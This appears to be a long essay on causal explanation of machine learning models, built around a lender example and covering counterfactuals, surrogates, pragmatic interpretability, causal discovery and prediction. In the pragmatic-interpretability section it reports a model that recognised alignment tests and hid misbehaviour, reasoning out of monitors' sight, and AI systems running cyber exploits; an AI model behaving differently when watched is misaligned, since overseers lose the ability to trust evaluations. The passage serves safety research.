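Karimi's theorem is about an unknown SCM that generated the data, but four of his six questions concern the trained model and its decisions. The model has its own SCM, and anyone with the code and weights already has its equations. The lender can therefore explain why savings of 2 gave a score of 2 without discovering anything about borrowers. An applicant who doesn't have the formula needs access to the model or its outputs, not a causal study of saving.

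Trained models also avoid one of the usual obstacles to answering counterfactual questions. As Pearl observes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, we can't rerun a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. With a deterministic network, we can answer the counterfactual question by rerunning the network on a different input and keeping everything else the same.

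Language models complicate this, because they usually choose each word, or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution that the network computes. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time to each of two prompts, and it has just said "yes" to the first. These probabilities don't determine whether it would have said "yes" to the second. It would have if the same random draw always produces the same answer to both prompts, but not if a draw that gives "yes" to one always gives "no" to the other.

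Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that we should treat the draw as pure chance. The first answer then provides no information about what the model would have said to the other prompt, so the probability is one half. One can estimate such probabilities by running the model repeatedly on the new prompt. Beckers proves that under this interpretation all three levels of the ladder give the same probabilities for questions about changing the prompt, though the questions at each level still mean different things.

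Other researchers represent the random draw with a hidden noise variable and keep it fixed when they change the prompt, which favours counterfactual answers close to the original. This can help with comparing models, but it hides small prompt changes that would have led to a very different answer by making them harder to find. On a real computer, the "random" numbers come from a deterministic program, so a full record of its state would determine the counterfactual answer in another way. Researchers therefore have to decide which of these causal models represents the system they want to explain, even when they know every weight.

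The internal workings of a large network are still hard to understand. Its equations are available, but a list of billions of weights is a poor explanation of how the network recognises a tumour.

### What remains of the claim

Karimi anticipates the charge that his theorems are circular. He says they state an ideal, much as the Bayes-optimal classifier does for prediction. That classifier is the rule that would make the fewest possible errors if we knew the true probabilities. Researchers normally don't have it, but they can use it as a limit to measure their methods against.

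The comparison is helpful, but it supports a weaker theorem. Two classifiers that always make the same predictions are equally good, even if their formulas differ. By the same standard, X + U and X − U are equally good causal models. We can also measure how many more errors a classifier makes than the optimal one. Karimi's theorems provide no such measure for explanations, so a rival model with one slightly wrong coefficient fails just as one with every arrow reversed does. He lists the effect of approximate causal models on explanations as a problem for future research.

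He also replies that partial causal knowledge is valuable. He argues that when conditions change, typically only one mechanism changes, so an explanation based on a different mechanism would still hold, much like Haavelmo's autonomous relations. This is a good reason to prefer causal explanations where the relevant mechanism is known, but in giving it he concedes that a useful explanation doesn't need the whole SCM.

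Karimi says that the amount of causal knowledge needed depends on the purpose. Explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies. He also does not insist that SCMs are the only suitable framework. He mainly argues that questions about AI explanation are causal, which is more plausible than the claim that each requires the true SCM.

An explanation has to agree with the true causal model only on the questions it is meant to answer. For the lender, the requirements vary widely with the question.

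| Question | What the lender needs |
|---|---|
| How would the score change if someone entered a different savings figure? | The formula, or the ability to run it |
| Do people with more savings repay more? | Representative records |
| How would savings change on average if incomes rose? | The causal graph, no hidden common causes, and suitable data |
| What would this applicant's savings have been with a higher income? | The structural equation for savings, up to a relabelling of luck |

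The last two rows are consistent with König and colleagues, who require a full SCM for individual advice but only the causal graph and causal sufficiency for advice based on a subpopulation. They think guiding action always requires some causal knowledge.

This remaining requirement can determine whether an explanation is true. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that two SCMs consistent with the same data may yield opposite explanations of the same trained model, each appearing certain. The lender would have this problem with the formula g = 2I. In its actual world, saving more would not have raised an applicant's score. In the Markov-equivalent world where savings pay for training and so raise income, an extra unit of savings would have raised the score by 1. The formula and the records are the same in both worlds, so a lender that offers either explanation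 should also state which causal direction it assumes between income and savings.

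## Can an explanation succeed without tracking causal structure?

Most of the disagreement so far has been about which causes an explanation should give, and how many. Some philosophers and researchers reject or weaken the premise that an explanation should give causes at all. They argue that a trained model has no causes to describe, that a false description can be good enough, that only usefulness matters, or that "cause" has too many meanings to serve as a standard.

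### Trained models as mathematics

Nothing causes 2 + 2 to equal 4. The lender's formula, f(S) = S, looks similar, since f(2) is 2 whether or not anyone calculates it. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) concludes that we should understand explanations of trained models by analogy with explanations in mathematics.

Buijsman is responding in part to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who describe a network that reads mammograms. They treat feeding in the image and passing signals between layers as causal processes that lead to the diagnosis. Buijsman agrees that causal processes take place on the computer's chip, but he doesn't think we want to explain those. The same software can run on many machines, and we judge each machine by whether it runs the software correctly. If a faulty chip returned 7 for savings of 2, we would say the computer had gone wrong, and f(2) would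 still be 2. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, adds that each run of an algorithm may use different physical parts of the computer, so a record of the hardware's activity would be a poor guide to the calculation.

Buijsman keeps most of the framework of causal explanation. The score still depends counterfactually on savings, and changing savings meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention if we delete the word "cause" from them. We can set savings directly, so that they no longer depend on anything else, and the change can affect the score only through the formula.

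The difficulty is that we explain the score by the savings and never the reverse. Yet if the score equals savings, we could just as well say that savings would have been 3 had the score been 3. Some philosophers answer that many inputs usually give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. Buijsman follows Marc Lange in rejecting this answer, because enough extra detail can remove the ambiguity. For example, a recourse method can pick out the single nearest input that would give a desired output. The lender's formula is already unambiguous, since each score corresponds to exactly one level of savings.

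Buijsman's own solution appeals to the order of execution. Any computer that runs f needs the savings before it can calculate the score, and changing the score mid-run would not change the savings. He is willing to let the causal direction of these runs determine the direction of the explanation.

But if explanations of a model get their direction from causal processes in computers, those processes are part of what makes the explanations correct. A rejected applicant is also asking about an event, the refusal of a particular application, and the right answer might be a computer fault that appears nowhere in the formula. A causal answer doesn't have to follow individual electrons, either. On Woodward's account, the stored figure for savings is a cause of the printed score if changing the figure would change the score, whichever transistors hold them.

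For most questions, the dispute has little practical effect. Buijsman wants explanations to describe correctly how outputs depend on inputs, which is what tracking a model's structure requires. The lender should tell the applicant the same thing whether or not we call that dependence "causal".

There is one kind of explanation for which it does matter. Lange calls it *explanation by constraint*, and Buijsman's best example concerns fairness. Suppose a lender wants to approve the same share of applicants in two groups, the same share of those who would repay, and the same share of those who would not. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of these people whom the lender approves, and e the share of the others whom it approves. The group's overall approval rate is

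bt + (1 − b)e = e + b(t − e)

If t and e are the same for both groups, the overall rates can match only if b is also the same or if t = e, which would mean the lender's decisions were unrelated to repayment. With t = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the lender approves 76% of a group in which 80% would repay, but only 55% of a group in which 50% would.

The derivation explains why lenders who meet two of the standards keep missing the third, a conflict that retraining the model could not remove. Because the derivation cites no causes, it is a counterexample to the claim that every explanation of a learned system must track causal structure. But it explains a limit on all models. It does not explain why a particular model misses one standard and not another, or why the two groups repay at different rates, which are still questions about causes.

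Buijsman's other example is less convincing. According to one theory, large networks generalise well because training first stores a great deal of information about the inputs and then discards whatever isn't needed for prediction. Buijsman presents this as a constraint, since every method of prediction faces a trade-off between compression and accuracy. But he also says the networks would have generalised worse without the second phase, which sounds like an ordinary causal claim about training.

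### Understanding from a false model

Erasmus and colleagues also argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. In their view, a list of all a network's weights, together with its input and architecture, would explain its output. Páez replies that even if people could see every weight, nobody would know how to interpret them in terms of the original inputs. He proposes that researchers stop arguing about the word "explanation" and ask what helps people understand a model. He takes understanding to mean being able to use one's knowledge of the model, for example to say what would have changed a result, to repair the model or to game it.

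Simple models that imitate complicated ones can help with this. Researchers might train a large model to predict diabetes, then fit a small decision tree to its predictions. A doctor can follow one path through the tree to see how a patient was classed as high-risk, and another to see what would have led to a different result. Such a *surrogate model* is always partly false. As the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin pointed out, an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same model, so there would be no need for both.

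Páez thinks a surrogate only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Will Fleisher similarly compares such methods to idealised models in science. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as if they took up no space, and this false assumption helps them understand why compressing a gas raises its pressure.

Páez also argues that a true account of a deep network is unattainable. Many different parameter settings would fit the training data equally well, so he concludes that nobody can verify which one produced a given output. That conclusion is wrong for anyone who has the model. The lender can read its model's parameters from a file, so it doesn't need to infer them from the training data. The argument from usefulness is much stronger.

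It also has the advantage of being testable. Páez describes an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues asked people to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and to predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules did better at identifying the decisive factor but not at predicting the advice. So by Páez's standard, the rules gave only partial understanding. Tests like this are uncommon. A survey he cites found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

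A surrogate can be accurate without being useful in this way. Suppose a lender uses the formula g = 2I, and savings follow income so closely that luck contributes a variance of only 0.01. A surrogate that multiplies savings by 1.98 would account for 99% of the variation in scores and be nearly right about almost every applicant. But someone who relied on it and saved more out of the same income would not change their score. A surrogate that rounded each score to the nearest whole number would make larger errors, but people could still learn from it that their score depends on income.

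An idealised explanation can therefore still track causal structure, provided that its errors don't affect the dependences people will rely on. Páez largely agrees, saying that a surrogate must also be "causal enough" for its users to grasp how the parts depend on one another, and that the causal detail this requires varies with context. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while someone else may be content with a small tree that contains a few spurious correlations. He argues well against demanding exact truth, but his argument leaves a weaker causal requirement in place.

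### Explanations judged by their use

Pragmatists about explanation start from what an explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues trace this idea in machine learning to earlier work, including Nyrup and Robinson (2022), which treats interpretability as relative to a purpose and judges it by its practical results. The dispute over Shapley values fits this view, because programmers and applicants needed different numbers from the same model.

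A causal realist can accept that the applicant's purpose determines which question the lender should answer, because that purpose doesn't affect whether the answer is true. The more serious challenge comes from researchers who doubt that looking for underlying mechanisms is a good way to make progress.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses a practical goal and a *proxy task*, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards that goal.

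Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to a recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, often measuring progress by how accurately they could reconstruct the activations from a few components. In hindsight, they found it hard to say what a lower reconstruction error meant. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier using these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

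Nanda and colleagues' leading example of success is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Without a complete account of how the model recognised tests, they could still discover that the 0% was misleading.

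Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and they don't call it useless. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by asking what the benefit would be. That is a fair warning against abandoning basic research, but a team that has to audit a model this month can't use it to decide what to do.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of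 a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is going better, but the resulting tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Partly for this reason, the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Such a monitor can work by association alone, if some pattern of activity reliably accompanies misbehaviour.

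Other parts of the new programme are plainly causal. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and Lindsey's team helps to investigate why. These investigations often depend on finding which features of the context drove a model's decisions. The team has prioritised answering particular causal questions over describing the network completely, which is a smaller change than abandoning causal explanation.

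### What success on a proxy task can establish

Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatists cannot avoid questions about internal structure, because success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, for example, the researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not think it was being tested. Two explanations fit the 8%. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's suspicion and revealed how it behaves otherwise, or it may have disturbed something else, such as the model's ability to recognise harm, and so produced misbehaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. To tell them apart, one could subtract random vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

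Joshi and colleagues cite several methods that worked in one setting and failed in another. Edits to a model's knowledge failed when someone paraphrased the question, and steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. They explain the disappointing results of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders in the same way, arguing that the training data had not determined which components would carry over to new data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly sympathetic review of the DeepMind proposal, adds that a proxy tends to drift away from the goal as people optimise for the proxy, which it calls Goodhart's law. The lender faces this problem when applicants borrow money to top up their savings.

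These failures show that pragmatists need evidence of generalisation. Whether they also need to know the causal structure depends on what they plan to do. The lender can predict repayment among applicants like its existing ones without knowing whether savings affect repayment, but it needs to know this if it plans to top up people's savings.

Even then, a randomised trial would establish the effect of a top-up, which is a causal fact, without revealing anything about income. Similarly, researchers who steer a network need to know what their intervention does, and they can often find out by experiment before they know how it works.

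Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks require different amounts of structure. Suppose two numbers inside a language model, a and b, represent the sentiment and the topic of a text, and a researcher recovers p = a + b and q = a − b instead. No information is lost, and a classifier can still compute the sentiment as (p + q)/2. But raising p by 2 while holding q fixed raises both a and b by 1, which changes the topic along with the sentiment. In their scheme, classification can work despite this kind of mixing. Steering may require only separating a group of related concepts from the rest, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual elements.

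A pragmatist could adopt this scheme, since the purpose decides how much structure to look for. The argument for going further is strongest where nobody can test a method under the conditions that matter. A model that can detect tests may behave differently in use, and developers can't stage a catastrophe to see whether their monitor catches it. They need a reason to expect good test results to hold in use, and knowing why a method works is one of the best.

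A causal account does not guarantee reliability in a new setting, because its assumptions may also fail there. Joshi and colleagues say the practical question is whether those assumptions hold in deployment. They also accept that extensive testing helps establish reliability, but only partly, and that researchers have not yet tested whether their framework can predict failures in advance. Their reply therefore supports the view that pragmatists need causal knowledge when they intervene, and often when they must rely on a method in conditions they cannot test, but don't always need to know the underlying mechanism.

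### Does "cause" mean one thing?

Any causal requirement, even a conditional one, assumes that we know what a cause is. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, doubt that one definition can serve every science. They use ordinary language philosophy, which studies how people use words. People say that the wind caused something to fall and that a man's anger caused a conflict. Scientists speak of causes both in particle decay and when economic turmoil raises mortality, and Kungurtsev and colleagues think these uses differ enough to call for different methods.

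They do find that talk of causes has a common function across fields, which is to describe the mechanisms that matter most to the systems each field studies. Researchers can describe these mechanisms more completely in some fields than in others. Equations may capture them fully in physics and engineering, but biology studies open systems whose processes interact at several scales, and the social sciences study people, who are too complex to model faithfully.

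They mainly criticize "causal machine learning" for treating a graph that satisfies statistical independence criteria as a discovery of real causes. They regard such graphs as one way among others to represent the world, and a poor one in sciences that normally use very different equations. They also say that researchers working with real data very rarely find a graph that passes all the independence tests, and that they themselves could not identify a single paper reporting one. They still consider causal methods useful as statistics, but they want definite causal claims about complicated systems to rest on consistent evidence from several fields, as in medicine, where researchers look for influences at multiple scales.

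This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who infers causes from data alone. It is less effective against causal models in general, because Pearl and Bareinboim insist that causal assumptions must come from outside the data. An expert who draws a graph from knowledge of how borrowers behave does much of what Kungurtsev and colleagues recommend.

Causal claims can have something in common even when people use "cause" in different ways. In an example that Kungurtsev and colleagues use to introduce causal graphs, rain makes roads slippery and reduces visibility, and both lead to accidents. After a crash, a road engineer might blame the surface and a driver might blame the visibility. They mention different causes because they have different interests, but each implies that the crash depended on what they mention, and either could be wrong. To track causal structure, an explanation only has to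 get such dependences right, whatever terms its field uses.

Ordinary usage even provides an argument against Buijsman. Programmers routinely say that a bug caused a crash, so anyone who takes ordinary usage as the guide has some reason to allow that software can have causes.

Kungurtsev and colleagues suggest that definite causal claims are easier to justify when a system is closed to outside influences and has a well-defined mathematical structure. A trained model nearly meets both conditions, while a population of borrowers meets neither. The lender therefore needs much more evidence to say that low income causes people to miss repayments than to say that low savings caused a low score.

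## What does causal explanation cost in computation, assumptions and accuracy?

Mattioli and colleagues claim that causal models need too much computation, assume too much and predict less accurately, but they give no data or citation for this. All three objections could apply to a lender that makes its decisions with a causal model. But if the lender keeps its existing model and uses causal knowledge only to explain it, it loses no accuracy, because the predictions stay the same.

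### Searching for a graph

Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That makes 27 diagrams, of which two run in a circle, leaving 25 causal graphs. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. At a billion graphs a second, a computer would need about 130 years to check every graph for ten variables.

Better search algorithms skip most of these graphs, but Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) proved in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that finding the simplest graph that can represent a given probability distribution exactly is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe. More data would not help, because the result holds even when the algorithm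 has the true distribution and instant answers to any question about which variables are independent.

The proof translates another hard problem into this one. The other problem is to decide whether, on a map of one-way roads, closing at most k roads can remove every circular route. Chickering and colleagues construct a distribution for which a sufficiently simple graph exists exactly when the answer is yes. A fast method for learning graphs would therefore also solve the road problem quickly.

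The task becomes manageable if the distribution is faithful to some graph and each variable has at most a known, fixed number of direct causes. It also becomes manageable under a weaker version of faithfulness that allows for unobserved variables, if researchers know a suitable order for the variables. Chickering and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in most real problems. But researchers sometimes do know an order. For example, a lender knows that last year's income came before this year's repayments.

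Constraint-based search methods, such as the PC algorithm, start by linking every pair of variables, then delete the link between any two that are independent, or independent given other variables. With records of income, savings and repayment, PC would detect that savings and repayment are unrelated among people with the same income, and would delete the link between them. It would leave the other two links without arrowheads, because three Markov-equivalent graphs fit the same records.

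Score-based methods score each graph on how well it fits the data, usually with a penalty for complexity, and often change one arrow at a time until the score stops improving. Continuous methods, such as NOTEARS, assign a weight to every possible arrow and adjust all the weights together, much as one trains a neural network, under a smooth constraint that rules out loops. They avoid stepping from graph to graph, but they can still miss the best graph.

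### Searching inside a network

Researchers who study a trained network can skip the hardest part of this search because they know the order in which the network computes its layers and can intervene on any component. They still have to find out which components matter.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network that also forms part of most language models. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one particular input, and restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it easy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible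 input is probably harder still.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show where the difficulty comes from. The network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The first component copies x₂, and the second and third both copy x₁. Two others are each 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

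A search that removes one component at a time, as long as the output stays correct, can miss the smallest circuit. Here it can remove the component that is always 0, but removing any one of the other five then gives wrong outputs, so the search stops. Removing both copies of x₁ and both components that compare the inputs would leave a single component that produces the correct output by itself. Guaranteeing the smallest circuit may require testing pairs, triples and larger groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

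Weaker goals take much less computation. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component it needs to do so, though it may contain many useless ones. For a network with 1,000 components, finding such a circuit takes around ten tests. Ensuring that no single component can be removed can take about a million. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time, often finds only quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its results vary so much between tasks.

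The amount of computation also depends on how researchers test a circuit. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their experiments on vision models, circuits that researchers had checked only on sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes to those inputs. The stronger guarantee requires much more computation per test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers circuits by regression on recorded activations instead of by intervening. Whether this saves time depends on how many locations in the network researchers want to examine.

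All these hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Explanations that ignore a network's insides can also be hard to compute. Finding the smallest set of input features that fixes an output is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, and calculating an exact Shapley value for a model with 30 features generally requires the value of more than a billion groups of features. Explaining large models can therefore take a lot of computation, whether or not the explanation is causal.

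### How often the assumptions fail

Causal faithfulness makes the search for a graph easier, so it matters how often the assumption fails. Exact cancellation should be rare, but we cannot distinguish it from near cancellation in a finite dataset. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how common near cancellation is. They generated random graphs of ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of every arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. They then checked whether any correlation implied by the graph, with or without other variables held fixed, fell below a threshold.

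| Threshold for the correlation | Share of models with a correlation below it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 70% |

It takes tens of thousands of records to detect a correlation of 0.01 reliably. With fewer, the PC algorithm may delete an arrow that belongs in the causal graph.

The shares are so high because effects can cancel in many ways. When income affects repayment both directly and through borrowing, the combinations of the three arrow strengths that cancel exactly form a surface, which has no volume. But the region close to that surface does have volume, and a larger graph has many such surfaces. Strong arrows help in a tree-shaped graph, where only one route connects any two variables, but much less in a graph with several routes between them.

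These figures describe possible models, and nobody knows how arrow strengths are distributed in real systems. Uhler and colleagues note that the problem would be worse if most strengths were near zero and milder if most were near the limits. PC relies on only some of the correlations, but this reduces the failures only slightly for general ten-variable graphs. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that some minimum strength is close to necessary for uniformly reliable inferences without substantial background knowledge.

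Background knowledge can remove much of the difficulty. Uhler and colleagues point out that if researchers already know the causal order of the variables, they only have to test whether each arrow is zero with the other earlier variables held fixed. A cancellation between two routes then no longer hides either one.

Knowing the order doesn't protect against hidden common causes, which seem to be the norm. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) say in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that researchers can rarely claim to have recorded every cause of an outcome. Data collection can create the same kind of problem. In the hospital records analysed in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), different measurements were missing for patients with and without an injury, so a model that seemed to predict injuries was mainly detecting which measurements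 were missing.

### When simulations reveal the answer

Researchers seldom know the true graph of a real system, so they often test discovery methods on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that many simulations reveal the causal order by accident.

The lender's world has the same flaw. Income has a variance of 1 and savings a variance of 2, because savings include the variation in income plus some of their own. NOTEARS chooses the graph with the smallest total squared error. For I → S, the error is 1 for income, which has no causes in the graph, plus 1 for savings given income, for a total of 2. For S → I, it is 2 for savings plus 0.5 for income given savings, for a total of 2.5. NOTEARS therefore chooses I → S, which is the correct direction.

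If the lender instead records income in a unit a tenth as large, every figure is ten times bigger and the variance of income becomes 100. The error is now 100 + 1 = 101 for I → S and 2 + 50 = 52 for S → I, so the method reverses the arrow even though nothing about the borrowers has changed.

Variance tends to build up along the arrows of a simulated graph. In Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, an effect had a larger variance than its direct or indirect cause more than 94% of the time on average. They wrote a simple program that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched the best continuous methods. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, no longer recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class.

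The finding discredits some high benchmark scores but does not show that causal discovery is impossible. PC is unaffected by units because it uses only independencies. But a method's success on simulated data is weak evidence that it will work on hospital or bank records, where units are conventional and an effect can easily vary less than its cause. For example, a dart player's distance from the board may vary by several metres while the darts still land within centimetres of the target.

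### Do causal predictors lose accuracy?

In theory, causal models should have an advantage when conditions change. If the mechanism that produces an outcome stays the same, a predictor that uses all the direct causes should keep working even if those causes become more or less common. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several populations, or "domains", so the researchers could train a model on some and test it on others.

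They used published research and expert advice to sort the features for each task. For diabetes, the four they called causal were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included obesity, which may contribute to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. The full set of 25 added probable effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

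Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain than the models trained only on causal features. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the majority outcome. In the five tasks whose features included probable effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Special methods for finding stable causal relationships did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

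Discovery algorithms did not make the idea work. PC identified causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI, a related method that allows for hidden common causes, did so in only 1. For unemployment, PC chose a person's occupation, which is a plausible cause, and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, which is more likely to be a result of unemployment than a cause.

The comparison is uneven because the full models had all the causal features as well as others. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal models had 5 features and the full models had 7,491. The study therefore measures how much worse predictions get when features are removed. It doesn't show that knowing the causes makes predictions worse. But researchers had often recommended using causal features to make predictions more robust, and the study is strong evidence against following that advice on ordinary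 tabular data.

The lender example shows how large a change has to be before restricting a model to causes improves its predictions. The lender has no income records, so a model restricted to causes of repayment has no inputs and predicts the average repayment for everyone. Suppose the lender moves to a new country where savings follow S ← aI + U₂. In the old country, a = 1. If the lender keeps using the score f(S) = S, the average squared error is (2 − a)² + 2.

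| Effect of income on savings in the new country (a) | Error using savings | Error ignoring savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| −1 | 11 | 5 |

The non-causal predictor remains better until the effect of income on savings has fallen by almost three-quarters, to about 0.27. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical lung cancer example in which a causally constrained model predicts worse than a competing model in the original study but better in a clinical trial.

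### Replies and later results

Machlanski and colleagues replied by re-examining three of the datasets with the largest gaps. They found that many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between domains. Many of the other features had a stable relationship to the outcome. Since a causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same across domains, they concluded that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes.

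This explains the results well, but it doesn't make causal features more useful. Nastl and Hardt had consulted the available research, and a practitioner would usually have nothing better. Nastl and Hardt also point out that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

Machlanski and colleagues support their reply with a simulation in which y = ax + s(b·r) + noise. They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones, and set s to 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model with all the features predicts better, and if it changes to −1, the model with only x does. The simulation shows that one should drop features whose relationship to the outcome reverses. It is weaker evidence about causation, because the equation is consistent with r being a cause of y, and only the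 label "non-causal" rules that out.

Lenders entering a new country usually soon obtain a few repayment records there. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when causal knowledge helps in this situation. In their setting, a researcher knows only that one of several sets of features should have a stable relationship to the outcome. The researcher trains a predictor on each set using plentiful old data, then uses the new records to choose one of the predictors.

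The result depends on the *margin*, the difference in squared error between the best candidate and the next best in the new population. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of new records needed is inversely proportional to the margin. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 requires about 100 records, whereas ordinary cross-validation might need about 10,000. If there are too few records for the margin, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new population is very different from the old one. The positive result also requires plenty of old data and some limit on how far the features have shifted.

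Researchers can lose less accuracy by keeping more features. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* predicts how long patients stay in hospital. On one dataset, a model with all the features accounted for 76.1% of the variation, and the same type of model with 21 features from a causal search accounted for 74.5%. A different learning method with causally selected features accounted for only 68.4%, so the choice of method can matter more than the restriction to selected features. But three features selected from data pooled across several hospitals accounted for just 52% on this dataset and 21% on another.

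Mattioli and colleagues are therefore right about many causal predictors, although the loss of accuracy varies widely. Their criticism doesn't apply to causal explanations of other models. A lender can keep an accurate score based on savings and use a separate causal graph to tell applicants what would happen if their incomes rose. If the graph is wrong, however, the advice could be misleading.

### Pretrained causal models

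The better model in the hospital study was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. It makes predictions on a new table without further training. Researchers have since built similar systems for causal questions. Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from simulated causal systems and then estimate the effect of an intervention directly from a new dataset. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) also draws on work on pretrained systems that propose causal graphs.

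These systems reduce the computation needed for each new problem by doing most of the work once, in advance. They still need assumptions, which are built into the simulator that generated the training examples. Suppose a simulator is equally likely to produce the lender's world or the world where savings cause repayment. The right answer for do(S = 1) is 0 in the lender's world and 1 in the other, but records of savings and repayment can't distinguish the two. A system trained to minimise squared error will answer 0.5, which is wrong in both. A better system would report that the answer could be 0 or 1, but it couldn't learn which from any amount of pretraining.

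*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) examines using models like TabPFN only for the prediction steps of an established method for estimating effects. In double machine learning, for example, they could predict savings and repayment from income. Better predictions can make the effect estimate more accurate if income is the only common cause, but they can't correct for a common cause that nobody recorded.

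### What partial causal knowledge can do

Part of Karimi's defense of causal explanation is that incomplete causal knowledge is still valuable. Whether it is enough depends on the question. A lender that only wants to forecast repayment among people like its existing customers needs no causal knowledge. If it plans to lend to a very different population, a short list of feature sets that may be stable can help, provided it also has some records from that population.

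Researchers can estimate the average effect of an intervention without knowing the exact graph. Reisach and colleagues cite a result that the causal order is enough, as long as there are no hidden common causes. If the order of ten variables is known, researchers can regress each variable on all the earlier ones instead of searching through 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Unnecessary arrows do little harm, because their estimated strengths approach zero as the sample grows.

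Without the order, researchers may still narrow down the answer. In the three graphs that fit the lender's records of income, savings and repayment, the effect of an extra unit of savings on repayment is either 1 or 0. The lender can therefore reject a savings scheme that would be worthwhile only if each extra unit raised repayment by more than 1, but it can't promise applicants that saving more would have any effect on repayment.

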